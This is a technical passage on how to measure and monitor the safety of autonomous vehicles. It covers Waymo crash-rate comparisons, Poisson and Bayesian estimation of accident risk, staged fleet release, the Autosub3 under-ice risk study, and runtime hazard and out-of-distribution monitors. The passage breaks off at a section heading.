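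The average driver is also a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive driving. A lower crash rate therefore doesn't establish that a car drives as well as the competent human driver referred to in the United Nations rules.

### Why Waymo's percentages are higher

Waymo's published reductions are larger than 68 percent mainly because they cover more severe crashes. On its safety page, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injury or death. Teoh and colleagues found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found a 79 percent reduction, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

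The close agreement on injuries hides quite different counts:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo's safety page, 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as the institute's. Teoh and colleagues generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but then went on their way, whereas Waymo counts any reported injury. Waymo's researchers have also added estimates of unreported crashes to the human figures in their published studies. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the institute's 1.49 becomes about 2.2, which is still far below 3.77, perhaps because of differences in streets, years and definitions. The two percentages agree because each study raised or lowered both of its rates together. Comparing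 Waymo's 0.67 with the institute's 1.49 would give a meaningless reduction of only 55 percent.

The 95 percent figure is based on very few crashes. In September, Waymo (2026) reported a total distance of 270 million miles. Its safety page gives a rate of 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers, which implies about 3 crashes over that distance where human drivers would have had 57. The advantage is clearly large, but two or three more crashes would noticeably lower the percentage.

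Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study involved an empty car. Of those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was aboard. Exposing fewer people to crashes benefits the public, unless robotaxis add traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Fault doesn't directly explain the reductions, since both Waymo and the institute count crashes regardless of who caused them.

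IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The study illustrates the problem, since it appeared in July 2026 but covered driving only up to December 2024, and three people had to read hundreds of crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report miles every month by location and type of operation, and to use standard codes for injuries and damage.

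### What the vehicle has to store

Most of these fields have to come from the vehicle. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022) advised Britain's Department for Transport on what slow-moving automated vehicles should record. One approach is to save data only when triggered by an event such as an airbag deploying, a rollover, an impact on the bodywork or a sudden change in the vehicle's energy. Because such events are rare, the recorder can keep the moments around each one in great detail, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

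Triggers work well for violent crashes but badly for gentle ones. A taxi that knocks over a cyclist at walking pace may not jolt enough to set off the recorder. This matters for robotaxis because the automated vehicle was stationary or moving at no more than 5 miles per hour in three quarters of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined. At the other extreme, Chapman warns that a very severe crash can destroy the sensors or the recorder.

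Chapman notes that rules for aircraft, trains and ships require continuous recording. The same fields would suit a survey drone, an unmanned ship or a warehouse robot, with hours or missions in place of miles. A continuous log also measures exposure. A recorder that runs only during a crash can document the three crashes in rain, but not the half a million rainy miles in which they happened. Storing everything is expensive and raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy, but an operator needs only a small part of the log to measure exposure: time, place, speed, weather, software version and who was driving.

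Chapman recommends combining records of harm with records of events that might have led to harm, and leaves the final thresholds to further consultation. A United Nations working group is drawing up requirements for the data that automated vehicles must store, according to TRL, a British transport research organisation.

Chapman recommends that a car record the moment it leaves its operational design domain separately from the moment it starts a manoeuvre to reach safety. The two times would help to test whether the car acts on a hazard soon enough. If the invented taxi meets snow at 10:00:00 and begins to pull over at 10:00:40, the record shows that it drove for 40 seconds in conditions nobody had approved it for. A single entry reading "stopped because of snow" would omit the delay.

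## Estimate accident risk from the record

The invented taxi fleet had 15 injury crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.5 per million. The same cars on the same streets could have had 11 or 20 crashes by chance, so an assessor wants to know which underlying crash rates are compatible with the count.

If crashes happen independently and the risk per mile stays constant, the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k crashes is

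P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

where m is the expected number, the rate multiplied by the miles. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which 15 or more crashes would have only a 2.5 percent chance. The upper end is the rate at which 15 or fewer would have that chance.

| Operating condition | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
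| Dry days | 7.0 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.40 to 2.06 |
| Dry nights | 2.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.65 to 4.67 |
| Rain | 0.5 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.2 to 17.5 |
| All | 10.0 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.84 to 2.47 |

The company promised fewer than 2 crashes per million miles, but the record doesn't establish that it kept this promise, because the interval for the whole fleet includes 2. If the true rate were exactly 2, the fleet would still have had a 16 percent chance of 15 crashes or fewer. If the true rate were 1.5, the fleet would need to drive about 23 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2, and it would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance.

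The figure for rain is much less precise, since the upper end of its interval is 14 times the lower end. This matters most for a car that often drives in rain. For example, a taxi that drives 40 percent of its miles on dry days, 20 percent on dry nights and 40 percent in rain has an expected rate of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 6.0 = 3.2 crashes per million miles, more than twice the fleet's. If only the rain figure varies across its interval, the taxi's expected rate ranges from 1.3 to 7.8.

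### When there are no accidents to count

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and the true probability of a death per mile is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applies the formula to this rate and finds that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5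 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

The same rule shows how little half a million miles in rain can prove. If the invented fleet had had no crashes in rain, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate there would have been 3 / 0.5 = 6 per million miles, which is the rate it recorded.

Each death on the record raises the required distance, from 275 million miles with none to about 435 million with one and about 578 million with two. Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, 5 billion miles would give a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion an 80 percent chance. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before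 release, and recommended other testing methods, along with regulation that adapts as evidence comes in.

Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so distance is no longer the obstacle for an operator of that size. But distance alone doesn't establish the claim, because the formula also assumes that nobody died, that the cars stayed the same throughout, and that their roads resemble those covered by the human death rate. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) pointed out, while the national death rate includes country highways and motorcycles.

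The normal distribution is inaccurate for small counts. For the three crashes in rain, the usual shortcut of the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root gives −0.8 to 12.8 crashes per million miles, but a crash rate can't be negative. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, all used this distribution. However, RAND's 275 million figure doesn't use it, and the 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, enough for the approximation to work tolerably. Kalra and Paddock also suggest exact intervals for counts below 30.

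In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the report cites neither of two aerospace studies that preceded it by almost 25 years. The safety researcher Phil Koopman called the report dated and listed reasons why its assumptions fail. A participant replied that the assumptions are normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a check on what a record could prove under the best possible conditions. This seems the right use for it, because if a company has too few miles even when every mile counts in full, there is no need to argue about the details.

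### Popov's method for a single car

The taxi that does 40 percent of its miles in rain needs its own estimate, but its record is far too short to provide one. Popov's method, DyAVSA (dynamic autonomous vehicle safety assessment), avoids this problem by assessing separately how risky each operating condition is and how much of its time the car spends there.

For the first question, the assessor expresses a belief about the accident probability per mile as a *Beta distribution*. Its two parameters, a and b, work roughly like miles already seen: a of them with an accident and b without. The expected risk is a / (a + b). After N more miles with r accidents, the updating rule is

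Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + r, b + N − r)

Suppose the taxi company's prior for the crash rate in rain is Beta(1, 500,000), with a mean of 2 crashes per million miles. After three crashes in half a million miles, the posterior is Beta(4, 999,997), with a mean of 4 per million, halfway between the prior mean and the raw rate of 6.

For the second question, Popov uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, which does the same for a set of shares that must add up to one. It has one parameter per operating condition, again comparable to miles already driven there, and the update simply adds the new miles:

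Dir(a₁, …, aₙ) → Dir(a₁ + N₁, …, aₙ + Nₙ)

The expected share of condition i is its parameter divided by the sum of them all. Accidents play no part in this update.

The car's overall risk is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share multiplied by its risk. The assessor is unsure of both the shares and the risks, so the overall risk has a probability distribution. Popov first calculates this distribution for one fixed set of shares, then averages over the Dirichlet distribution of shares. The upper tail of the result gives the probability that this particular car fails to meet the safety claim.

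The update to the risks can use the fleet's pooled record, while the update to the operational profile can use the car's own miles. In Popov's approach, the manufacturer doesn't send out the fleet's average profile, because it is no use to an individual car. If the link to the manufacturer fails, the car can continue with its own data until the link returns.

In Popov's example, five cars each drive a total of 100 miles across five operating conditions. One car, AV3, drives 45 of its miles in the most dangerous condition. None of the cars has an accident. The risks in the table are expected accidents per thousand miles, calculated here from Popov's parameters.

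| Condition | Share before | AV3's miles | AV3's share after | Fleet's miles | Risk before | Risk after, AV3's data | Risk after, fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45 | 27.5% | 127 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 30 | 20.0% | 123 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 7 | 23.5% | 109 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 9 | 19.5% | 76 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 9 | 9.5% | 65 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

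Under condition 1, the prior is Beta(2, 299), so the expected risk is 2/301, or 6.6 per thousand miles. Updating the prior with AV3's 45 clean miles gives Beta(2, 344), which lowers the expected risk to 5.8. Using the fleet's 127 clean miles instead gives Beta(2, 426) and an expected risk of 4.7.

Multiplying each condition's share by its risk and adding the results gives an expected risk per mile of 0.0023 before the driving. Afterwards, AV3's expected risk is 0.0030 on its own data, or 0.0026 on fleet data. Its overall risk has risen even though the risk in every condition has fallen, because it drove mostly in the more dangerous conditions. AV1, which kept to easier conditions, has an expected risk of 0.0019 on the same fleet data. The fleet average of 0.0025 would not show either car's risk. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such results to warn or stop only the cars that do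 not meet the claim given their own mix of conditions, instead of recalling every car.

Popov acknowledges that the examples are contrived. The cars in them would have an accident every few hundred miles, and the prior profile has the weight of only 100 miles, so another 100 miles move it halfway to the new data. A real profile built from 10,000 miles would adapt too slowly, because the rule never discards old miles. If a car moved from a dry city to a wet one and drove 1,000 miles entirely in rain, its profile would still put rain at only 9 percent of its driving. The model also treats each mile as a separate random draw, although rain comes in spells. Popov proposes replacing the draws with a model of how cars pass from one condition to another.

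A more serious assumption is that evidence about one condition should not change an assessor's estimate of the risk in the others. This may be false, because a single software fault might cause crashes in both rain and darkness. Popov tested how much the assumption matters by linking the five risks with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen strength of dependence. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the prior overall risk was about four times what it was under independence, so its standard deviation roughly doubled. The expected risk stays the same, but a very high risk becomes more likely. It is still an open question how to choose the strength of dependence from evidence.

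### Conservative Bayesian inference

Popov's method requires a complete prior for every condition. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a complete prior usually assumes more than the assessor knows. The extra assumptions do little harm when accidents are plentiful, but they can determine the estimate when accidents are rare. For example, a second assessor might start with Beta(2, 250,000) for the invented fleet in rain, which has a mean of 8 crashes per million miles. After the same three crashes, this assessor's estimate would be 6.7, compared with the first assessor's 4.

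In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify. Infinitely many complete priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the data are taken into account. The result is a lower bound on the confidence that the assessor's own complete prior would give, as long as the stated beliefs and the model of the driving are sound.

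The first theorem in Zhao and colleagues' work starts from two beliefs about X, the unknown probability of a death per mile. The assessor is confident to degree θ that X meets an engineering goal ε. The assessor is also certain that X is no lower than some floor, because tyres and engines fail even if the software is perfect. The claim to test is that X is at most p, a looser limit than the goal. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

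θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining probability just above the limit, because an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one when its fatality rate barely exceeds the limit. A car far above the limit would probably have killed someone by now, so miles without a death soon count against that possibility.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, the goal at a hundredth of that rate, and the floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. The table gives the miles needed for 95 percent confidence. The figures for one death come from applying the theorem and the standard formula to the same inputs.

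| Deaths on the record | Standard formula | Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the goal | Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million | about 1.6 billion | about 2.0 billion |

Confidence in the standard formula caps the chance that a car with the same death rate as human drivers would pass the test by luck, while the conservative figure is the probability that the car meets the limit, given the stated beliefs and the record.

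A single death lowers confidence so much because of the floor on the death rate. The assessor has said only that the car probably meets its goal, not by how much, so the worst prior can put that whole belief at the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. At that rate any death would be extremely unlikely, and the first one therefore removes almost all of the belief that the car meets its goal. An assessor who could justify a further belief about rates between the goal and the limit would get a less severe answer.

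The saving from 275 to 69 million miles comes entirely from the 90 percent prior confidence. At 95 percent, the formula requires no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, from the past record of similar systems, and from simulation. Even so, 90 percent confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than people is a strong belief to hold before the car has driven anywhere, and a regulator should examine the confidence figure more closely than the mileage. The method does have a built-in restraint, because no amount of clean driving will support a limit stricter than the engineering goal.

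Like the standard formula, the theorem assumes that miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt this, such as a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a car to make several mistakes in a row. They extended the method to assessors who have such doubts and found that assuming independence is harmless in some cases but not in others. If an assessor starts with too little confidence, driving without failures may eventually lower it. A long run without failures can also be a sign that the miles are correlated, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent miles.

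Popov has a different objection, which is that a method with a single accident rate can't follow a car from easy conditions into hard ones. Each side has identified a real weakness in the other. For injury crashes, where the counts are large enough to outweigh most priors in at least the common conditions, Popov's division by condition seems worth its extra assumptions. For deaths, where an operator may have none or one to go on, the conservative method is safer. (It can also be applied to the errors of a classifier, such as a runtime monitor.)

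### Growing a fleet in stages

An operator cannot drive 69 million clean miles before carrying passengers, because it needs their fares to pay for the driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a solution called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which the operator releases the fleet in stages. Before each stage, the assessor uses conservative inference to calculate the lowest defensible probability of completing a limited amount of future driving without a failure. Clean driving in one stage then supports a larger next stage.

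An invented case shows how the calculation works. An assessor is 90 percent confident that a new taxi is free of any fault that could make it run a red light, and will say nothing about how often it would do so if the fault exists. Before any driving, the guaranteed probability of a clean first stage is 90 percent, however short the stage. After a clean first million miles, the worst case improves:

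| Next stage | Lowest probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 97.4% |
| 3 million miles | 95.1% |
| 10 million miles | 92.7% |

If the operator doubles its total mileage with each stage, every stage after the first starts with the same 97.4 percent guarantee. If it instead goes straight from 1 million miles to 10 million more, it loses most of the assurance that the first million provided. The worst case for the longer stage is a fault rare enough not to have appeared in the first million miles but common enough to appear in the next 10 million.

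The first stage has the weakest guarantee because it rests on the prior belief alone, which is a reason to keep a person behind the wheel and speeds low during that stage. The scheme also assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones. Accident-free miles in quiet suburbs don't support the same guarantee in the city centre, and earlier miles may no longer apply if the system is updated between stages.

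### What earlier miles prove after an update

Zhao and colleagues' second theorem lets an assessor give the old version's record some weight after an update. It combines the assessor's beliefs about the old version with their confidence that the new version is no worse. Discarding the whole record at each update would keep the invented fleet, which gets a new version every five weeks, from ever building up evidence, while counting every old mile in full would assume that no update ever makes anything worse.

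Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. For the new version to reach the same 95 percent confidence, it needs the following distance of its own, again without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

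If an operator has one percent doubt that an update does no harm, it needs 19 million miles of driving to re-establish a claim about deaths. The example fleet would take almost two years to drive that far, and by then the operator would have replaced the version 19 times. An operator that updates this often can't re-establish the claim by driving. It needs other grounds for confidence that each update does no harm, such as results from running both versions on the same recorded scenes.

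The mileage in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles an entirely new car would need because the assessor starts from different beliefs. The assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding the old evidence, but they think comparing the results with and without it is informative.

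Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version makes it harder to show that the new version is safe. The worst prior assigns part of the doubt to the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it less safe. The longer the old version drives without a death, the more likely this possibility becomes.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the new situation its own prior belief. Their example keeps the software fixed and changes the season from winter to summer. Difficult scenes make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, which they take to justify 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car meets its goal. A thousand winter scenes without a failure then replace only about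 120 such summer scenes, even though summer driving should be easier, and the benefit levels off as winter scenes accumulate. They leave the combination of new software and new surroundings to future work.

### Autosub3, a vehicle with few missions

All these methods need either many miles or a strong prior belief. Britain's National Oceanography Centre had neither when it planned to send Autosub3, an unmanned submarine 6.7 metres long, beneath the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in January 2009. The accident to be avoided was losing the vehicle, as had happened to its predecessor under another Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. Autosub3 had never been lost, but all its missions had been in open water where, unlike under an ice shelf, a vehicle in trouble can surface and wait for the ship.

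The engineers did have a fault log. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths describe how they used it to estimate risk. The vehicle had developed 67 faults in 43 missions. Eight outside experts judged how likely each of 63 faults would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. In-house experts judged the faults from the last few missions. The estimate thus used faults in place of the missing accidents, and near misses and disengagements may serve the same purpose for cars.

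The experts disagreed widely. Their individual averages for the probability of loss per fault under an ice shelf ranged from 0.07 to 0.39. Brito and Griffiths found that some experts tended to give low probabilities and others high ones, so they averaged each group's judgements separately to build an optimistic and a pessimistic model. Both groups considered some faults very dangerous. In one case, a recovery line came loose and jammed the propeller motor. The ship could deal with this in open water, but the optimists put the probability of loss under an ice shelf at 0.98.

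To get from faults to missions, Brito and Griffiths adapted the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The probability of surviving to distance r is

S(r) = the product, over all faults at distances up to r, of (1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the experts' probability that fault i would cause a loss, and nᵢ is the number of entries in the log that reach at least that far. In the ordinary estimator Pᵢ would be 1, because each event is a death. A fault with a 0.6 chance of causing a loss, at a distance that 20 entries reach, multiplies the survival probability by 1 − 0.6/20 = 0.97.

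The centre's director set an acceptable risk of loss for each of four possible campaigns. The first estimates were far above it.

| Campaign | Acceptable risk | Estimated risk, optimists to pessimists | Monitoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum missions, no sea ice in front of the glacier | 10% | 26% to 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum missions, with sea ice | 17% | 40% to 81% | 33 km |
| Desired missions, no sea ice | 20% | 53% to 86% | 43 km |
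| Desired missions, with sea ice | 23% | 64% to 96% | 48 km |

In the optimistic model, survival under the ice fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres and by only 2 over the next 70, because faults tended to appear early. The team could therefore reduce the risk by monitoring the vehicle over an initial distance before sending it under the ice, since most of the early faults would appear while it could still be recovered. The last column gives the monitoring distance that Brito and Griffiths calculated would bring each campaign within the director's limit. They also redesigned a faulty actuator and removed that mission's faults from the data, and assumed ten short trial missions without a fault. Both steps lower the estimated risk, but they rely on repairs and trials whose success had not yet been shown.

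The ship arrived to find no sea ice, and the first three missions under the glacier went as planned. On the fourth, the vehicle hit the ice 55 kilometres in and came back damaged. It had discovered a ridge some 300 metres high that the scientists badly wanted to survey. Three in-house experts put the chance that such a collision would cause a loss at 58 percent. The director approved two further missions after the team added the new faults to the model and estimated the risk at about 5 percent for each mission and 9 percent for the two together, provided the team first monitored the vehicle for 48 kilometres.

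Critics have objected that the approach relies on a single vehicle and on expert opinion. Griffiths and Trembanis defended the thorough study of one vehicle's history, but conceded that judging what a fault might have led to can be "rife with speculative interpretation". *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss* later used a network of causes and effects to extend the experts' judgements to environments they had not considered, which increases the reliance on those judgements.

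Both extra missions succeeded, which Brito and Griffiths attribute to the vehicle's reliability. But two safe returns are weak evidence that the risk was 9 percent. If the true risk had been 40 percent, Autosub3 would still have come back more often than not. The estimate was most clearly useful for showing the team that the danger lay in the first 30 kilometres, where they could do something about it.

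## Detect hazards while the system runs

Autosub3's team could watch for early faults over 48 kilometres before sending the vehicle under the ice, but an autonomous taxi approaching a closed lane has a few seconds. In that time, an onboard system must detect the hazard, and something other than the function that caused it must respond.

### Main function, checker and fallback

Designers usually divide the work among a main function, a checker and a fallback. The main function, often a neural network, proposes an action. The checker assesses whether the action, or the function that produced it, can be trusted. If it can't, a switch transfers control to the fallback, which is dependable but less capable. Engineers can keep the checker, switch and fallback simple enough to verify by conventional means, even though they can't fully verify the network.

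An aviation standard, ASTM F3269, describes this arrangement. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies it to an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. The aircraft has two such networks, which make their larger errors on different sides of the line. When one performs badly, the monitor switches to the other before resorting to the fallback. A sudden change of controller can jolt the aircraft, and a reading that hovers around the threshold could flip control back and forth, so the design phases the old controller out gradually and prevents repeated switching.

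A checker protects best when it shares little with the function it checks. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental car whose checker has its own computer and its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and can brake the car itself. The lidar sits low at the front, where it can detect objects too close to the car for the roof sensors. The checker depends on the main system only for the planned path, but if the car leaves that path, the checker monitors the wrong strip of road.

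### Rules from physics

The simplest monitors calculate whether the vehicle can still avoid what is in front of it. *Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed: a taxi travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres behind a parked van, has 3 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm when the figure falls below a limit. A minimum safe distance is more directly useful because it includes the time and space that braking takes. Pan and colleagues use

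s = vτ + v² / (2a) + b

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes respond, a the available deceleration and b a buffer. They set a at 7.5 metres per second squared. With an illustrative delay of 0.3 seconds and a buffer of half a metre, a car at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second) needs

8.33 × 0.3 + 8.33² / 15 + 0.5 ≈ 7.6 metres.

At 60 km/h, the vehicle needs 24 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the stopping distance at 30 km/h grows to 12.3 metres, and a monitor that still assumes a dry road will apply the brakes almost 5 metres too late.

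The monitor also has to identify which objects are in the car's path, which is harder on a bend because the body of the car sweeps a wider path than its wheels. Pan and colleagues tested three ways of marking out that path. In simulation, they placed a cylinder at its outer edge and drove the car at it at up to 30 km/h, on a straight road and on curves with radii from 6 to 26 metres. A slanted box in front of the car detected the cylinder every time, but too late to prevent a collision in 36 percent of trials. A strip traced by the two rear corners missed the cylinder in 58 percent. An outline calculated from all four corners detected it every time with no collisions, so detection rates alone would not have distinguished this method from the slanted box.

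Sensor noise can make a lidar scan show an object that isn't there, so the checker normally waits until two or three scans in a row show the object before it brakes. At ten scans a second, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 0.8 metres during each extra scan. If an object is already very close and blocks enough of the path, the checker brakes at once.

Rules of this kind need no training data, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But they assume present motion will continue, so a pedestrian standing at the kerb has no defined time to collision until they step out.

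### Faults, disagreements and the edge of the domain

Other monitors look for faults in the equipment. A blur check measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and raises an alarm when an image has too few crisp edges. A blocked-camera check looks for a patch of the image that stays the same while the car moves. Fog also softens edges, so a blur alarm doesn't identify the cause, but the car has reason to slow down either way. Neither check can detect that a camera has been knocked two degrees to one side, because its images are still sharp and still change. Hartsell and colleagues suggest passing the alarms from several such checks to a diagnosis program, which finds the fault that would explain them all.

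When two sensors measure the same quantity, a monitor can compare their readings. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a van as 42 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a radar measures it as 35 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The difference is 7 metres and the combined typical error is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 metres, so the readings are about 3.1 combined typical errors apart. A monitor with a limit of 3 would raise an alarm. The alarm wouldn't show which sensor was wrong, and there would be no alarm if heavy rain hid the van from both sensors.

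A monitor for the operational design domain compares the vehicle's position, its speed and the weather with the approved limits. Position is the easiest of these to check. According to the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber's test cars in 2018 could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped. At the edge of the map, a car warned the person on board and slowed down if nobody took over. There was no such mechanism for the rule against driving in heavy rain or snow, so the person on board had to apply it. This kind of monitor also cannot detect danger inside the domain. One of these cars killed a pedestrian on a dry, lit road, on a route the fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

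### Inputs unlike the training data

Unfamiliar inputs can mislead a learned component. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a detector for such inputs, tested on a simulated car that uses camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The detector works in five steps.

1. Train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Cai and Koutsoukos used 8,160 images with little or no rain. The network learns to rebuild images of that kind, so the *reconstruction error*, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, tends to be larger for anything else.
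2. Measure the reconstruction error on a further 2,040 images of the same kind, the calibration set.
3. For each new image, find the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. This share is the *conformal p-value*. If 51 of the 2,040 have an error that large, it is 0.025.
4. Rebuild the image ten times with small random variations, which gives ten p-values p₁ to p₁₀, and combine them into M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1)) × … × (εp₁₀^(ε−1)) dε. M becomes large only when many of the p-values are small. Ten values of 0.5 give about 0.2, and ten values of 0.01 give about 180 million.
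5. Keep a running score, S, which starts at zero. For each image, add the logarithm of M, subtract a constant δ, and reset the score to zero if it goes negative. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The last two steps are needed because p-values for familiar images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every p-value below 0.05 set off the alarm, one familiar image in twenty would do so, or about one a second at the camera's 20 images per second. In one setting that Cai and Koutsoukos tried, δ is 6 and the threshold is 156. With natural logarithms, an image whose p-values are all 0.5 lowers the score by about 8. An image whose p-values are all 0.01 raises it by 13, so twelve of these in a row, or 0.6 seconds, set off the alarm.

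Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 emergency-braking episodes that began at 90 to 100 km/h. In 92 of them the rain became heavier than anything in the training images. With the settings above, the detector missed none of the 92 and raised no false alarm in the other 108. In one rainy episode the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle ahead. (Comparison with a radar would have exposed an error that large.)

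The perfect score may overstate how well the detector works, because Cai and Koutsoukos seem to have chosen its settings on the same 200 episodes. The alarm came on average 0.93 seconds after the rain had passed the training range, which is a detection delay and not the warning time before a collision. They also ended each simulation at the alarm, so the test doesn't show whether the car could still have stopped.

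### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

A harmless speed-limit sign by the road also briefly raised the detector's score, because the sign was unfamiliar and the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct it well. In another of Cai and Koutsoukos's tests, black lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69.

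Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show the same thing in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very unlike those in training, yet the controller often kept the pole up, especially when the mass changed.

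Familiar inputs can be dangerous too. If the van ahead brakes hard on a dry day, the camera images look like thousands in the training set, so the detector's score stays near zero while the gap closes.

A monitor trained on past failures avoids part of this problem because it learns what precedes errors instead of what looks strange. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared the two approaches in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted an image as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. They measured each monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing.

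| What the monitor uses | Score on 4,439 images |
|---|---|
| How unusual the network's internal signals are | 0.73 |
| Internal signals, after training on failures | 0.78 |
| The network's output, after training on failures | 0.83 |
| Output and internal signals, after training on failures | 0.81 |

The output includes the network's confidence in each lane, the lane's length and curvature, and whether two lanes nearly coincide. Adding the network's internal signals did not clearly improve the prediction of failures. Similarly, for a network that plans the car's path, the car's motion, driving command and planned path predicted failures better (0.92) than the internal signals did (0.87). These results suggest that an independent monitor can be useful without access to the inside of the network. However, a lane drawn half a metre out of place often has no effect on where the car goes.

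### Errors that matter to the planned path

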